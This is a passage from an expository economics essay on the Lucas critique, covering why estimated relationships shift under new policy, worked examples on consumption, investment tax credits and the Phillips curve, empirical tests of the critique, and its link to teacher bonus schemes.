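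In Kenya, Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer studied prizes for teachers based on scores in the district's exams. They also gave pupils a separate exam that didn't count towards the prizes, and recorded teachers' attendance and the homework they assigned. Scores rose only on the exams that counted. Attendance and homework stayed about the same, and teachers held more sessions to prepare for the tests. None of the unrewarded measures got worse, so they give no evidence that the prizes diverted effort from other work. But there was little evidence that the children had learned more, which was the goal.

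A null result would be strong evidence against the theory if the agents had started on a flat wage, the bonus had clearly increased the rewarded work, and researchers had measured the neglected work without the agents' knowledge. Among the workplace studies here, only the one of flat-wage factories in Fujian meets all these conditions, and defects rose there.

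## Why estimated relationships shift when policy changes

A government can rarely test a tax or an inflation rate on half the country, the way a factory can test a bonus on half its workers before adopting it. Its economists therefore usually forecast the effects of a new policy from relationships estimated in past data. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the standard way of making these forecasts was wrong in principle, and that more data or better statistical methods wouldn't fix it.

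The method he criticised describes the economy with an equation of this form:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, including output, prices and employment. x(t) is government policy and other outside influences, and ε(t) is a random shock. F is the form of the relationships, and θ is a list of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, they put the future values of x under that policy into the equation, keep θ fixed, and calculate y.

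Lucas objected to holding θ fixed. F and θ summarise the decisions of households and firms, and most of those decisions depend on what people expect. A firm can't decide whether to buy a machine without some view of future taxes and prices. If the government changes its policy, a sensible firm changes that view, and so changes how it responds to today's taxes and prices. An economist who holds θ fixed is in effect assuming that people will still expect the old policy after the government adopts a new one.

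The parameter θ can be perfectly accurate under the old policy and still be wrong under the new one, as can the education ministry's ratio of test scores to university places.

### Forecasting a tax that nobody has tried

The economist Jacob Marschak worked on a simpler version of the problem in 1953. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, explains it with the example of a tax on a good that nobody has taxed before. If the government had used the tax before, economists could look up what happened. To predict the effects of a new tax, they need to know something about how buyers and sellers make choices.

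Suppose buyers of coffee want 120 − 2P tonnes when they pay P dollars, and growers supply P tonnes when they receive P dollars. Without a tax, the price is $40 and growers sell 40 tonnes. With a 50% tax, buyers pay 1.5P when growers receive P, so the market balances when 120 − 3P = P. Growers then receive $30, buyers pay $45, and sales fall to 30 tonnes. An economist who knew only how the price had varied with the weather could not have predicted these changes.

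The recorded relationship between prices and weather is a reduced-form relationship, meaning one estimated under a single regime without modelling the choices behind it. Buyers' and growers' responses to price are closer to structural parameters, which are quantities such as tastes and costs that economists assume stay fixed when the regime changes. Marschak's method also requires the new policy to work through something that has varied before. Here the tax works through the price, and buyers have faced different prices in the past. The old data would be of little help if the government instead introduced a tax that changed at random, in a market where buyers and growers had never faced that kind of uncertainty.

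Buyers in this example care only about today's price. If they could store coffee and expected the tax to end next year, they would put off buying, and 120 − 2P would no longer describe their demand. Lucas extended Marschak's analysis to people who look ahead like this.

Lucas thought most of his argument was implicit in Frank Knight's 1921 work on uncertainty, Milton Friedman's 1957 theory of consumption and John Muth's 1961 theory of expectations. He also credited Marschak and the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen with anticipating the criticism, although he traced the standard method itself to Tinbergen. Knight had stated the underlying difficulty, which is that we have a problem of knowledge only because the future differs from the past, yet we can solve it only to the extent that the two are alike.

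### Why good forecasts are no defence

The large economic models of the early 1970s forecast the next few quarters well, and Lucas expected their forecasts to improve. If the parameters θ were fixed, this success would be a good reason to trust the models on policy too, because small random shocks would make both short-term forecasts and long-run simulations accurate.

But Lucas noticed that forecasters didn't behave as if θ were fixed. They rarely used data from before 1947, although annual figures back to 1929 were easy to get and more data should have sharpened their estimates. They often re-estimated their equations. When an equation had recently forecast too high, they lowered its constant term by the average error. These adjustments to the constant term explained why the actual forecasts from the Wharton model, a leading model of the time, were better than those from its published equations.

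Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed a method that resembles this practice. They let θ drift, so that each period it equals its previous value plus a random step, and they gave recent observations more weight. If the typical step is 0.01 a quarter, a forecaster who knows today's θ will be wrong about next quarter's by about 0.01. The typical error grows to 0.1 after 25 years and keeps growing without limit. The model can therefore be excellent for forecasting the next quarter but useless for comparing policies over decades.

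Lucas thought part of the drift came from people adjusting their decisions to changing conditions, though he accepted that some had other causes, such as new technology. His explanation is disputed. Whatever causes the drift, a forecaster can do well by noticing changes in θ soon after they happen, while someone evaluating a new policy has to know in advance how that policy will change θ.

### Rational expectations

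To work out how θ changes, Lucas needed a theory of what people expect, which he took from Muth's *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961). Muth proposed that expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory", meaning that people forecast using the true probabilities implied by the regime they live under.

One of Muth's examples was a crop that farmers must plant before they know its price. In the coffee market without the tax, suppose growers plant one tonne for each dollar of the price they expect. The price is then (120 − expected price)/2. If they always expect last year's price, a price of $50 leads to $35 the next year, then $42.50, then $38.75. They plant too much after every high price and too little after every low one. An outsider who understood the pattern could make money by growing coffee in the right years or by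 selling forecasts, and Muth argued that such opportunities should disappear as people take them. If growers expect $40, the price is $40, apart from the effect of unpredictable variation in the harvest.

Muth thought growers' average forecast made good use of the available information. He didn't claim that growers solve equations, agree with each other or predict perfectly. He also argued that economists should study how people form expectations because they need to predict how those expectations will change when the system changes. Lucas later made a very similar argument.

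### Spending from a new income

Lucas's first example is consumption. In Friedman's theory, people spend a share k of their permanent income, which is the steady income that would be worth as much to them as the income they expect to receive. Suppose their income is the sum of a part that wanders slowly and a part that is just this year's luck. Muth had shown that the best forecast of income in any future year is then an average of past incomes that gives less weight to older ones. This leads to a rule that an economist could estimate:

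spending = k × [(1 − d) × this year's income + d × (average of incomes so far)]

Here d is the value today of a dollar next year. In the average, the current year has a weight of 1 − m, and each earlier year has m times the weight of the year after it.

Let k be 0.9, d be 0.95 and m be 0.6. The rule fits the data well, and an extra $1,000 of income this year raises spending by $387. Now the government announces a payment to the consumer, who learns its terms when the first $1,000 arrives.

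| Payment | Actual rise in first-year spending | Forecast from the fitted rule |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000, once only | $45 | $387 |
| $1,000 every year | $900 | $387 |
| $1,000, rising by 2% every year | $1,452 | $387 |

The fitted rule gives the same forecast in every row because it uses only income already received. For the constant yearly payment, the forecast gradually catches up, reaching $592 in the second year and $895 in the tenth. For the growing payment, however, the forecast settles at about 60% of the true effect, so the error persists.

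A policy can also change the rule itself. Suppose the government adds random payments that average zero but double the variance of the lucky part of income. This year's income now predicts future income less well, so the consumer gives it less weight. With these numbers, m rises from 0.6 to about 0.7, and spending from an extra dollar falls from 39 cents to 31.

The old equations can fail as soon as a new policy starts, although some economists hoped that θ would change slowly enough for them to work for a few quarters. The first row of the table shows why. A temporary income-tax surcharge lowers income briefly, just as a one-off payment raises it briefly. Households hardly cut their spending in response, so the share of their after-tax income that they spend jumps at once.

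These calculations assume that people know about the policy. The economist Franklin Fisher had remarked that a government may be unable to fool everyone all the time but still able to fool everyone some of the time. Lucas agreed, but did not think this helped the standard method. If a policy works by surprise, nobody can say how consumers will revise their expectations, and there is no reason to think that a rule fitted to the old regime will predict the change correctly.

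### A tax credit that comes and goes

The second example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. In 1967, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how such credits affect investment. Lucas considered their work the best of its kind, but they treated every credit as permanent. Governments often introduce a credit in a slump so that firms will hurry to invest before it ends.

A firm cares about the cost of using a machine for a year, which is the purchase price plus a year's return on that money, minus the machine's value at the end of the year. With Lucas's figures of 14% for the cost of capital and 15% for yearly depreciation, a $100 machine costs $114 − $85, or $29, to use for a year without any credit. A permanent 10% credit lowers the purchase price to $90, but it also lowers the value of the used machine, because buyers can get a new one for less. The yearly cost therefore falls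 only to $26.10.

If the credit will be gone next year, the firm buys the machine for $90, and the used machine keeps its full value of $85. Using it for the year then costs only $17.60. Firms that expect a credit soon also have a reason to wait, which makes investing more expensive while there is no credit.

| How firms expect the credit to behave | Yearly cost without credit | Yearly cost with credit | Fall in cost |
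|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent once introduced | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| On for one year after an average of five years off | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| On and off in alternate years | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

In Lucas's model, the rise in the amount of equipment that firms want is proportional to the fall in cost. The effect of switching on the credit is therefore about 4.5 times the standard forecast in the second row and about 7 times in the third. The general formula for the fall, per dollar of credit, is

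1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the cost of capital, δ is depreciation, q is the chance of a credit next year if there is none now, and p is the chance that a current credit continues. Taxes on profits multiply every row by the same factor, so they don't affect the ratios.

Lucas found here that a policy was probably several times more powerful than its supporters had estimated, though people often cite him as showing that government policies don't work. Much of the policy's effect, however, is to move investment from one year to another. In the second row, the average yearly cost over the whole cycle is $28.52, only 48 cents less than if the government had never offered a credit.

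The multiples are rough because Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year. He thought that more realistic delays would make the multiples somewhat smaller. He also declined to say what the American credit of 1962 had done, because it was new and nobody could know what rule firms thought the government was following.

### Inflation and output

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Large forecasting models had included such a relationship since 1955, and their simulations implied that a country could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, calls this inference a classic example of the error Lucas identified. Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already argued in the late 1960s that permanently higher inflation would not change average unemployment.

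Lucas's version uses output instead of unemployment. Sellers work in many separate markets. A seller wants to produce more when her own price rises relative to other prices, but not when all prices rise together, since her costs of living then rise too. She sees only her own price, p_i, which is the sum of the general price level, p, and a local difference, z_i. (All prices and quantities here are in logarithms, so differences are roughly percentages.)

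From past experience, she expects the general price level to be p̄, with a variance of σ². The local difference averages zero and has a variance of τ². When she sees an unusually high price, her best guess is that part of the surprise is local and part is general. The local share is

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

Her best estimate of the general price level is therefore (1 − θ)p_i + θp̄. If her output rises by β for each unit by which her price exceeds that estimate, it rises by θβ(p_i − p̄). Averaged over many markets, the local differences cancel, which leaves

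y = θβ(p − p̄) + trend

Subtracting last year's price level from both p and p̄ doesn't change the gap between them, so this is the same as

y = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation) + trend

Suppose β is 1, τ is 2% and σ is 1%, so θ is 0.8. If people expect inflation of 2%, output is 0.8% above trend in years when inflation is 3% and 0.8% below trend when it is 1%. An economist with decades of such data would find a clear and stable trade-off and calculate that inflation of 4% keeps output 1.6% above trend.

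The government now aims for 4% every year. Once people expect 4%, it no longer surprises them, and output returns to trend. The slope of the relationship is still 0.8, but the line has shifted.

| Regime | Slope | Output at 4% inflation | Output at 5% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People expect 2%, σ is 1% | 0.8 | +1.6% | +2.4% |
| People expect 4%, σ is 1% | 0.8 | 0 | +0.8% |
| People expect 4%, σ is 4% | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2% |

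In the last row, the government has also made the price level less predictable. Sellers now attribute most price surprises to general inflation and hardly respond to them. A government that tries to raise output with frequent surprises therefore weakens the response it relies on.

Heckman describes the error as leaving out a variable. Expected inflation belongs in the equation, but an economist can omit it without noticing while it stays constant, because the constant term absorbs its effect. The equation then appears to break down when expectations change, whether because of a policy or an outside shock.

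Economists had tried to test Friedman and Phelps by adding past inflation to the equation and summing the coefficients to get the long-run effect. Lucas showed that this test can reject their view even if it is right. Suppose half of any rise in inflation typically carries over to the next year. People know this, so the coefficient on this year's inflation is 0.8 and the coefficient on last year's is −0.4. They sum to 0.4, which looks like a permanent gain in output of 0.4% for each extra point of inflation, although no such gain exists. In a 2011 panel discussion, which Hoover and Young (2013) published as *Rational Expectations*, Lucas recalled that everyone who ran such tests, including himself and his co-author Leonard Rapping, had rejected Friedman and Phelps.

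Glasner (2013), in *The Lucas Critique Revisited*, objects that the example is too special to support a general conclusion. The economy has only one good, and the only thing that can go wrong is that sellers misjudge the price level. He suspects that average output might depend on inflation if higher output in one market raised demand in others, though he hasn't worked out such a model. This is a fair objection to the claim that inflation can never raise output for long, but it weakens Lucas's case against the standard method of assuming that θ stays fixed whatever the policy less. A single plausible example in which θ changes is enough to show that economists have to defend that assumption.

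### How much depends on rational expectations

The trade-off can disappear even if people are less well informed than Muth's growers. Suppose that each year they move their forecast of inflation halfway towards what inflation has just been. When the government raises inflation from 2% to 4%, output is 1.6% above trend in the first year, then 0.8%, then 0.4%, and the gain keeps halving. An economist who relied on the original curve would still be wrong, though the error would take slightly longer to appear.

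But if people never abandon this habit, a different relationship is stable. The government could raise inflation to 4%, then 5%, then 6%, while people would expect 2%, 3% and 4%. Output would stay 1.6% above trend as long as inflation kept rising by a point a year. An economist who had included the halfway rule in her equation would forecast this correctly. Lucas's argument applies to her equation only if people eventually notice that they underestimate inflation by two points every year and start forecasting differently.

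So the negative argument requires people to change how they forecast when the regime changes, a much weaker condition than making the best possible forecasts. The economist Herschel Grossman states this weaker condition as people taking account of the processes that actually generate what they are trying to forecast. Evans and Ramey (2001), in *Adaptive Expectations, Underparameterization and the Lucas Critique*, study people who use a simple rule like the halfway one but adjust its speed to suit their circumstances. They find that the critique still applies to monetary policy in a range of cases, but not in some regimes where a small change in policy leaves the best speed unchanged.

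The numbers depend more on rational expectations. The first-year figure of $900 for a permanent payment, the sevenfold effect of the tax credit and the immediate return of output to trend all depend on people understanding the new regime, which can be a strong assumption. Robert Shiller, another member of the 2011 panel, pointed out that in a model with rational expectations, home buyers would make statistical forecasts from past house prices, but for a long time no reliable index of house prices existed. He and Karl Case created one and found that hardly anyone wanted the data.

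### Evaluating rules

Lucas's alternative is to treat policy as a rule that responds to the state of the economy, and to let θ depend on the rule:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

Here λ describes the policy rule and η(t) is the part of policy that remains random. A new policy is a new λ, which changes both what the government does and how everyone else responds. The economist has to work out the function θ(λ), which means separating what people want and can do from what they expect.

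In the inflation example, β reflects sellers' willingness to work more now and less later, and τ reflects how much local conditions vary. Lucas saw no reason for either to change when the government changed its policy on demand. An economist who finds a slope of 0.8 under the old regime and knows that τ is 2% and σ is 1% can calculate that β is 1. She can then predict that the slope will fall to 0.2 if σ rises to 4%, without having seen such a regime. An early study, *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, took a shortcut by keeping two existing forecasting models and letting only their expectations respond to the new policy.

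Building models on tastes and technology answers the Lucas critique only if both stay fixed when policy changes. Glasner doubts that they can serve as a foundation, because what people demand and the trade-offs they make also depend on the state of the whole economy. In *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), he concludes that the critique "devours its own offspring", meaning the models that economists built in response to it.

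Economists can forecast how people will respond to a policy only if it follows a rule that people understand. If the government makes a series of unannounced decisions that follow no pattern, people will learn about the change slowly and perhaps mistake it for noise. Lucas thought that no model, present or future, could forecast their response. A government that wants to know how its citizens will react therefore has to tell them what it is going to do. Lucas claimed only that economists have no scientific way to measure in advance how well a wise official who decides case by case would do, not that fixed rules would produce better results.

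Heckman notes that, even for a well-understood rule, Lucas compares the economy before the change with the economy after people have adjusted, and doesn't analyse the period in between. An education ministry replacing fixed salaries with bonuses could hope to use Lucas's approach to forecast how schools would eventually behave. It would learn much less about the first few years, while teachers were still finding out how the bonuses worked and whether the ministry meant to keep them.

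## How much the Lucas critique matters in the data

Lucas proved that a change of policy can shift an estimated relationship, but he used assumed numbers to show how far. Most economists who looked for such shifts in real data found very little. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, calls this a puzzle because most economists believe the critique is important.

### How the tests work

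Testing the critique requires a change in policy rule with a known date. Economists usually use a change in how the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, sets interest rates. Paul Volcker, who became its chairman in 1979, fought inflation much harder than his predecessors had. John Taylor estimated that the Fed raised its rate by about 0.8 percentage points for each extra point of inflation from 1960 to 1979, and by about 1.5 points from 1987 to 1997.

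She then fits a reduced-form equation, such as one that predicts inflation from past inflation and output, to the whole period and to each part separately. Suppose the equation has three coefficients and the data cover 206 quarters. The squared errors add up to 105 with one set of coefficients and 100 with two. Two sets always fit at least as well as one, so she has to judge whether the gain is more than luck. The standard method, the Chow test, divides the gain per extra coefficient (5/3) by the remaining error per spare observation (100/200), which gives 3.3. If the coefficients had not changed, a value above about 2.65 would arise only 5% of the time, so she concludes that the equation has shifted.

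In 1992, Carlo Favero and David Hendry compared breaks in a policy rule with breaks in people's behaviour. Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, explains their reasoning with a small model. The price level p depends on the money supply m and on the price level that people expect next period:

p = α × (expected future p) + βm

A fraction μ of any change in the money supply lasts into the next period. Leaving out random shocks, the solution under rational expectations is

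p = βm / (1 − αμ)

Here p and m are in logarithms, and in this example α and β are both ½. If changes in the money supply are permanent, μ is 1 and a 1% rise in money raises prices by 1%. If half of each change disappears by the next period, μ is ½ and the same rise in money raises prices by only 0.67%. A change in μ should therefore produce a break in the price equation at the same date.

Favero and Hendry found a break in the rule for the money supply, but one set of coefficients fit the demand for money over the whole period, even though their equation included expected inflation. They concluded that people's expectations weren't rational. Farmer thinks this goes too far, because people may take time to learn a new rule, or several sets of expectations may be consistent with the same rule. In the second case, the price equation need not depend on μ.

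Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found "virtually no evidence" to support the critique. Their own tests of British money demand also went against it. But according to Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, the survey also showed that few economists had tested the critique carefully, which is why much of the evidence was missing.

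### Do the tests miss real shifts?

A test's power is its chance of detecting a break that exists. Lindé measured it by simulating an economy in which the critique holds by construction, then applying the kind of test Favero and Hendry used to the simulated data. In samples of realistic length, the test couldn't reliably detect the shift. Psaradakis and Sola (1996), in *On the power of tests for superexogeneity and structural invariance*, had also found in simulations that such tests can lack power.

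The tests may also find little because relationships shift very little. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, calculated how much they should shift in a simple model of output, inflation and interest rates. The table gives one reduced-form coefficient, the share of any gap between output and its normal level that carries over to the next period. Under a weak response to inflation, the central bank raises its rate by 1.1 points for each point of inflation, and under a strong response it raises the rate by 2.5 points.

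| How far people look ahead | Weak response to inflation and output | Strong response to inflation only | Strong response to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Moderately | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| A lot | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Almost entirely | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The coefficient changes in every row where people look ahead at all, as Lucas said it would. But the change is large only in the last row, a case Rudebusch considers implausible.

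He then simulated a more realistic quarterly model 5,000 times for each of several pairs of rules. The rules were based on estimates of what the Federal Reserve did before and after about 1980. Each sample had 30 years under one rule and 30 under the next. He assumed that people recognised the new rule at once and that the economist knew the date of the change, which should both make a break easier to find. Where people looked ahead, the Chow test typically found a break in about 6% of samples, barely above the 5% expected by chance if nothing had changed. The highest rate was 15.8%, which rose to 45% when he roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates.

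Rudebusch doesn't think low power explains this, because the average coefficients themselves hardly differed between rules. He also traced how inflation and output would respond to shocks and got similar results from all the fitted equations.

Small differences can still matter for long-run questions. In the economy where people look ahead a lot, the coefficients on past inflation added up to 0.90 under one rule and 0.72 under another. Taken literally, the first fitted equation implies that keeping output 1% above normal forever would raise inflation by 2.6 points, and the second implies 0.8 points. An economist could safely use either equation to forecast next year's inflation, but not to choose a permanent inflation rate. Lucas had made the same distinction between forecasting and evaluating policy.

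Lindé disagrees about the size of the shifts. In *Monetary Policy Analysis in Backward-Looking Models*, he finds that a typical model without explicit expectations becomes considerably unstable when the policy rule changes. Rudebusch objects that the type of economy Lindé simulates doesn't match how real economies move over time, and that his rules are for the money supply, which is hard to interpret for much of the period.

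### Counting the change in the errors

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found one reason why the Chow test, the standard test for breaks, misses them. The test assumes that an equation's errors are equally large before and after a policy change, but a new policy rule can change the size of the errors as well as the coefficients. In their simulations, a tougher rule cut the typical error in the inflation equation from 1.55 to 0.65. The large errors from the first period then make the change in the coefficients harder to detect.

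Lubik and Surico assumed that the central bank first raised its rate by 0.4 points for each point of inflation and later by 1.5. The table shows how often each test detected the break. The samples in the first two columns are about as long as the real American ones, with 82 quarters before the change and 61 after.

| Equation | Standard test | Test allowing for changed errors | Same test, 150 quarters in each period |
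|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3% | 17% | 12% |
| Inflation | 9% | 45% | 78% |
| Interest rate | 91% | 94% | 99% |

The standard and corrected tests both nearly always detect the change in the central bank's behaviour. An economist using the standard test would usually conclude that nobody else's behaviour had changed. The corrected test is much better at detecting breaks in inflation but still misses most of the breaks in output.

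The size of the assumed policy change also matters. When a central bank raises its interest rate by less than the rise in inflation, the real interest rate falls, and expectations of inflation can become self-fulfilling. Rudebusch's method couldn't handle this, so he raised Taylor's estimate of the rate's response to inflation in 1960–79 from 0.81 to 1.1, which excluded the kind of change that Lubik and Surico think took place. When they simulated a milder change, from 1.5 to 2.5, their corrected test detected it in only 16% of samples for output and 23% for inflation.

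In actual American data from 1960 to 2005, the standard test detected no break in the output or inflation equations, but the corrected test detected breaks in both and in the interest-rate equation. The best estimates of the break dates are 1980 for interest rates, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output.

This is fairly good evidence that the relationships shifted at about the time of Volcker's change, but weaker evidence that his policy caused the shift, because the shocks to the economy might have become smaller. Lubik and Surico reply that smaller shocks would have made inflation steadier but no less persistent. In their simulations, a standard measure of persistence falls from 0.69 to 0.29 when the policy changes, and barely changes when only the shocks get smaller. American inflation did become less persistent, but the argument depends on their model being roughly right.

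### Do structural equations hold up better?

Lucas's remedy was to build models on tastes, technology and explicit expectations. If it works, those models should stay accurate after a policy change that makes the older kind fail. Using American data from 1966 to 1997, Estrella and Fuhrer compared forward-looking equations, which explained inflation and output by what people expect to happen next, with backward-looking ones, which used only past values.

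The backward-looking equations accounted for 81% of the variation in inflation and 90% of the variation in output. The forward-looking ones fitted worse than guessing the average each quarter, although Estrella and Fuhrer warn that this measure isn't an entirely fair test of these equations. They also report that some forward-looking models may be less stable across policy changes than better-fitting backward-looking models.

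This counts against the idea that a model is safe because it includes tastes and expectations, though it doesn't refute Lucas's negative argument. Such a model's parameters can still shift if the economist has misunderstood what people want, what constrains them or how they form expectations. Rudebusch lists other structural models that have failed stability tests, including an equation for investment and a full model of the economy with optimising households and firms. These failures also show that the tests can detect some breaks in samples of this length.

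### Oil, food and the 1970s

Many economists came to accept the critique because American inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s and the Phillips curve seemed to vanish. Lucas and Thomas Sargent called this "econometric failure on a grand scale". *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) reports that most of the economists who had built the Keynesian forecasting models agreed that policy can change behaviour, and said that econometricians had long known it, but denied that this had caused the failure.

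Alan Blinder argued that inflation rose because governments were unlucky with the supply of oil and food, not because they chose higher inflation and people adjusted to it. He wrote that the Phillips curve fitted well again once economists added oil prices, and he found no evidence that the coefficients on past inflation had shifted. Lawrence Klein made a similar point with the Wharton model, in which a change in taxes or spending produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment, while a jump in food or fuel prices raised both. Otto Eckstein used another large model to divide the blame among six shocks, ranking the energy crisis first and fiscal policy last. He later concluded that changes of policy regime had been a minor source of forecasting errors.

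The reply is persuasive about the 1970s. An oil embargo can raise prices and put people out of work whether or not anyone changes how they forecast. But Blinder and Klein could add oil prices only after they knew that oil mattered, so the better fit is weaker evidence than a good forecast would have been. Eckstein also measured the effects of policy with the type of model that Lucas had criticised. Even if oil explains the whole decade, a government might still have been unable to keep unemployment low by accepting permanently high inflation.

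Klein also proposed a different remedy, in which economists would repeatedly survey people about what they expect and model how the answers change, instead of assuming that people's expectations match the model.

### Changes that people half expect

Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon applied the Lucas critique to Lucas's own method. Lucas compares an economy in which people expect the old rule to last forever with one in which they expect the new rule to last forever. But if governments do change their rules, people with rational expectations should allow for such changes. According to Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Cooley and his co-authors showed that the strategy of Lucas and Sargent is therefore "itself vulnerable to the logic of the Lucas critique".

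Lucas's tax credit example shows how the critique could matter. With his figures, a permanent 10% credit lowers the yearly cost of using a $100 machine by $2.90. If firms think there is a one in ten chance each year that a new government will abolish the credit for good, the cost falls by $3.75 instead, because a machine bought with the credit will be worth more if later buyers can't get it. An economist who assumed the credit was permanent, as the government said, would underestimate its effect on cost by almost a quarter.

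Christopher Sims extended this argument. If people always have a range of possible policy rules in mind, what looks like a new regime may be one they had already allowed for. Their behaviour would then change little, and the reduced form could stay stable even with rational expectations. This is another possible explanation for the weak test results.

Grossman proposes modeling why governments choose their policies, then forecasting what happens when their aims or constraints change. This approach is consistent, but the economist must predict the behavior of politicians as well as households and firms. For rare changes that few people expected, Lucas's simpler comparison may be a reasonable approximation.

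### Using policy surprises to evaluate a new rule

In 2023, Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf proposed a way to evaluate new policy rules without a full model of tastes and technology. Economists can estimate how output and inflation respond when a central bank surprises people, either by moving today's interest rate or by changing expectations of future rates. McKay and Wolf showed that, under certain conditions, the right combination of these surprises has the same effect as a new rule.

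Suppose a central bank's rule is to raise its interest rate by half as much as inflation rises. An economist wants to know what would happen after an oil shock if the bank instead raised the rate by as much as inflation rises.

| Event | Rate this year | Rate next year | Inflation this year | Inflation next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the old rule | +2 | +1 | +4 | +2 |
| Surprise rise in this year's rate | +1 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
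| News of a higher rate next year | 0 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Oil shock, the surprise rise and half of the news | +3 | +1.5 | +3 | +1.5 |

In the last row, the rate rises by exactly as much as inflation in both years, as the new rule requires. If households and firms care only about the interest rates they expect, they respond the same way whether those rates come from a new rule or from surprises under the old one. In that case, the last row shows what would happen under the new rule. The economist doesn't have to work out how people form their expectations, because the estimated responses already include that.

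People need to learn both years' rates at the start. With only the first kind of surprise, the economist could make the rule hold this year, but next year the rate would be 1 point higher and inflation 1.7 points higher. An older method closes such gaps with a new surprise each year. This is the mistake Lucas described, because it assumes people keep being surprised by a rule they should have understood.

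The method needs evidence on as many kinds of surprise as the new rule involves, but the historical record contains only a few. McKay and Wolf therefore use the mix of these that comes closest to the new rule. The method also assumes that effects are proportional, so that a surprise four times as large has four times the effect. That is plausible for small changes but much less so for a rule that would create unprecedented economic conditions.

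The method fails if the rule affects people other than through the path of policy they expect. In Lucas's model of inflation, for example, a rule that makes the price level more erratic weakens sellers' response to every price surprise, and this change would not show up in estimates from the old regime.

### When an old relationship is risky to use

Relying on an old relationship is riskier the larger, more permanent and more visible the policy change is. The evidence is clearest for size. Rudebusch found small effects for the changes that the Federal Reserve had made, and he warns against using the same equations for rules outside that experience. Estrella and Fuhrer similarly note that stability tests can cover only the kinds of change that have already happened. A given change is also riskier where behaviour depends heavily on the policy, as in Rudebusch's economy with high sensitivity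 to interest rates.

People have more reason to revise their habits after a lasting change than after a single surprise. But a temporary policy can also mislead a forecaster if the changes in her data were lasting, as with the one-off payment in Lucas's consumption example. She should therefore check whether the new policy will last about as long as the changes in her data did.

Visibility matters because people can't adjust to a rule they haven't noticed. But it isn't enough by itself, because the people in Rudebusch's simulations noticed every change in the rule immediately, yet the equations stayed nearly the same.

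An education ministry could reasonably use its old ratio of test scores to university places to forecast the effects of a one-year trial that pays a few schools $50 a point. It would be unwise to use the ratio for a permanent, well-publicised bonus of $500 a point in a country where teachers have only ever earned fixed salaries.

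## How the two explanations fit together

When an education ministry starts paying teachers for test scores, they may drop other work, and the ministry's forecast of what the bonus will achieve may be wrong. A small change to the earlier two-task example, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how these risks are connected and that either can occur without the other.

Suppose workers differ in diligence, d, which is how much of each task a worker does on a fixed wage. Her cost of effort is the same as the teacher's, with d in place of 1:

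C = ½(t₁ − d)² + ½(t₂ − d)² + ½(t₁ − d)(t₂ − d)

The employer counts t₁, and the value of the work is t₁ + t₂. On a fixed wage, every worker sets both tasks equal to d. An analyst who studies a sample of workers closely enough to measure the value of their work will find that it is exactly 2 × t₁ for each worker.

Now the employer pays 1 per unit of t₁. Workers respond with

t₁ = d + 4/3 and t₂ = d − 2/3

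so the relationship becomes value = 2 × t₁ − 2. A worker with a d of 1 raises her measured output from 1 to 2.33. The old equation forecasts a value of 4.67, but the true value is 2.67. After subtracting her effort cost of 0.67, the employer would expect the surplus to double from 2 to 4. It actually stays at 2.

Output and value are still perfectly correlated, because differences between workers reflect only diligence, so only the level of output is misleading. Similarly, the Phillips curve shifted without changing slope when people came to expect higher inflation.

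The forecast can fail even if the bonus draws no effort away from the second task. The table shows the same worker and bonus under three assumptions about how the tasks interact.

| Tasks | True value | Old equation's forecast | Surplus (2 on a fixed wage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (C₁₂ = ½) | 2.67 | 4.67 | 2.00 |
| Independent (C₁₂ = 0) | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Complements (C₁₂ = −½) | 4.00 | 4.67 | 3.33 |

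In the last two rows the bonus is a good idea, but the forecast is still too high. The two tasks moved together in the old data because diligence raises both equally, whereas the bonus acts directly on only one of them.

Workers can also put effort into the wrong task while the analyst's forecasts are perfect. If the employer has paid this bonus for years and all the analyst's data come from those years, she will find that value = 2 × t₁ − 2 and forecast without error. But if the tasks are substitutes, the workers are still neglecting the second one, and the employer would do better to halve the bonus.

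### When only some workers respond

So far everyone has responded to the bonus in the same way. Suppose instead that half the workers have a d of 1 and half a d of 2, and that half of each group ignore the bonus. This gives four groups of equal size. The tasks are again substitutes.

| Worker | First task | Second task | Value | Old equation's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1, ignores the bonus | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
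| d = 1, responds | 2.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| d = 2, ignores the bonus | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| d = 2, responds | 3.33 | 1.33 | 4.67 | 6.67 |

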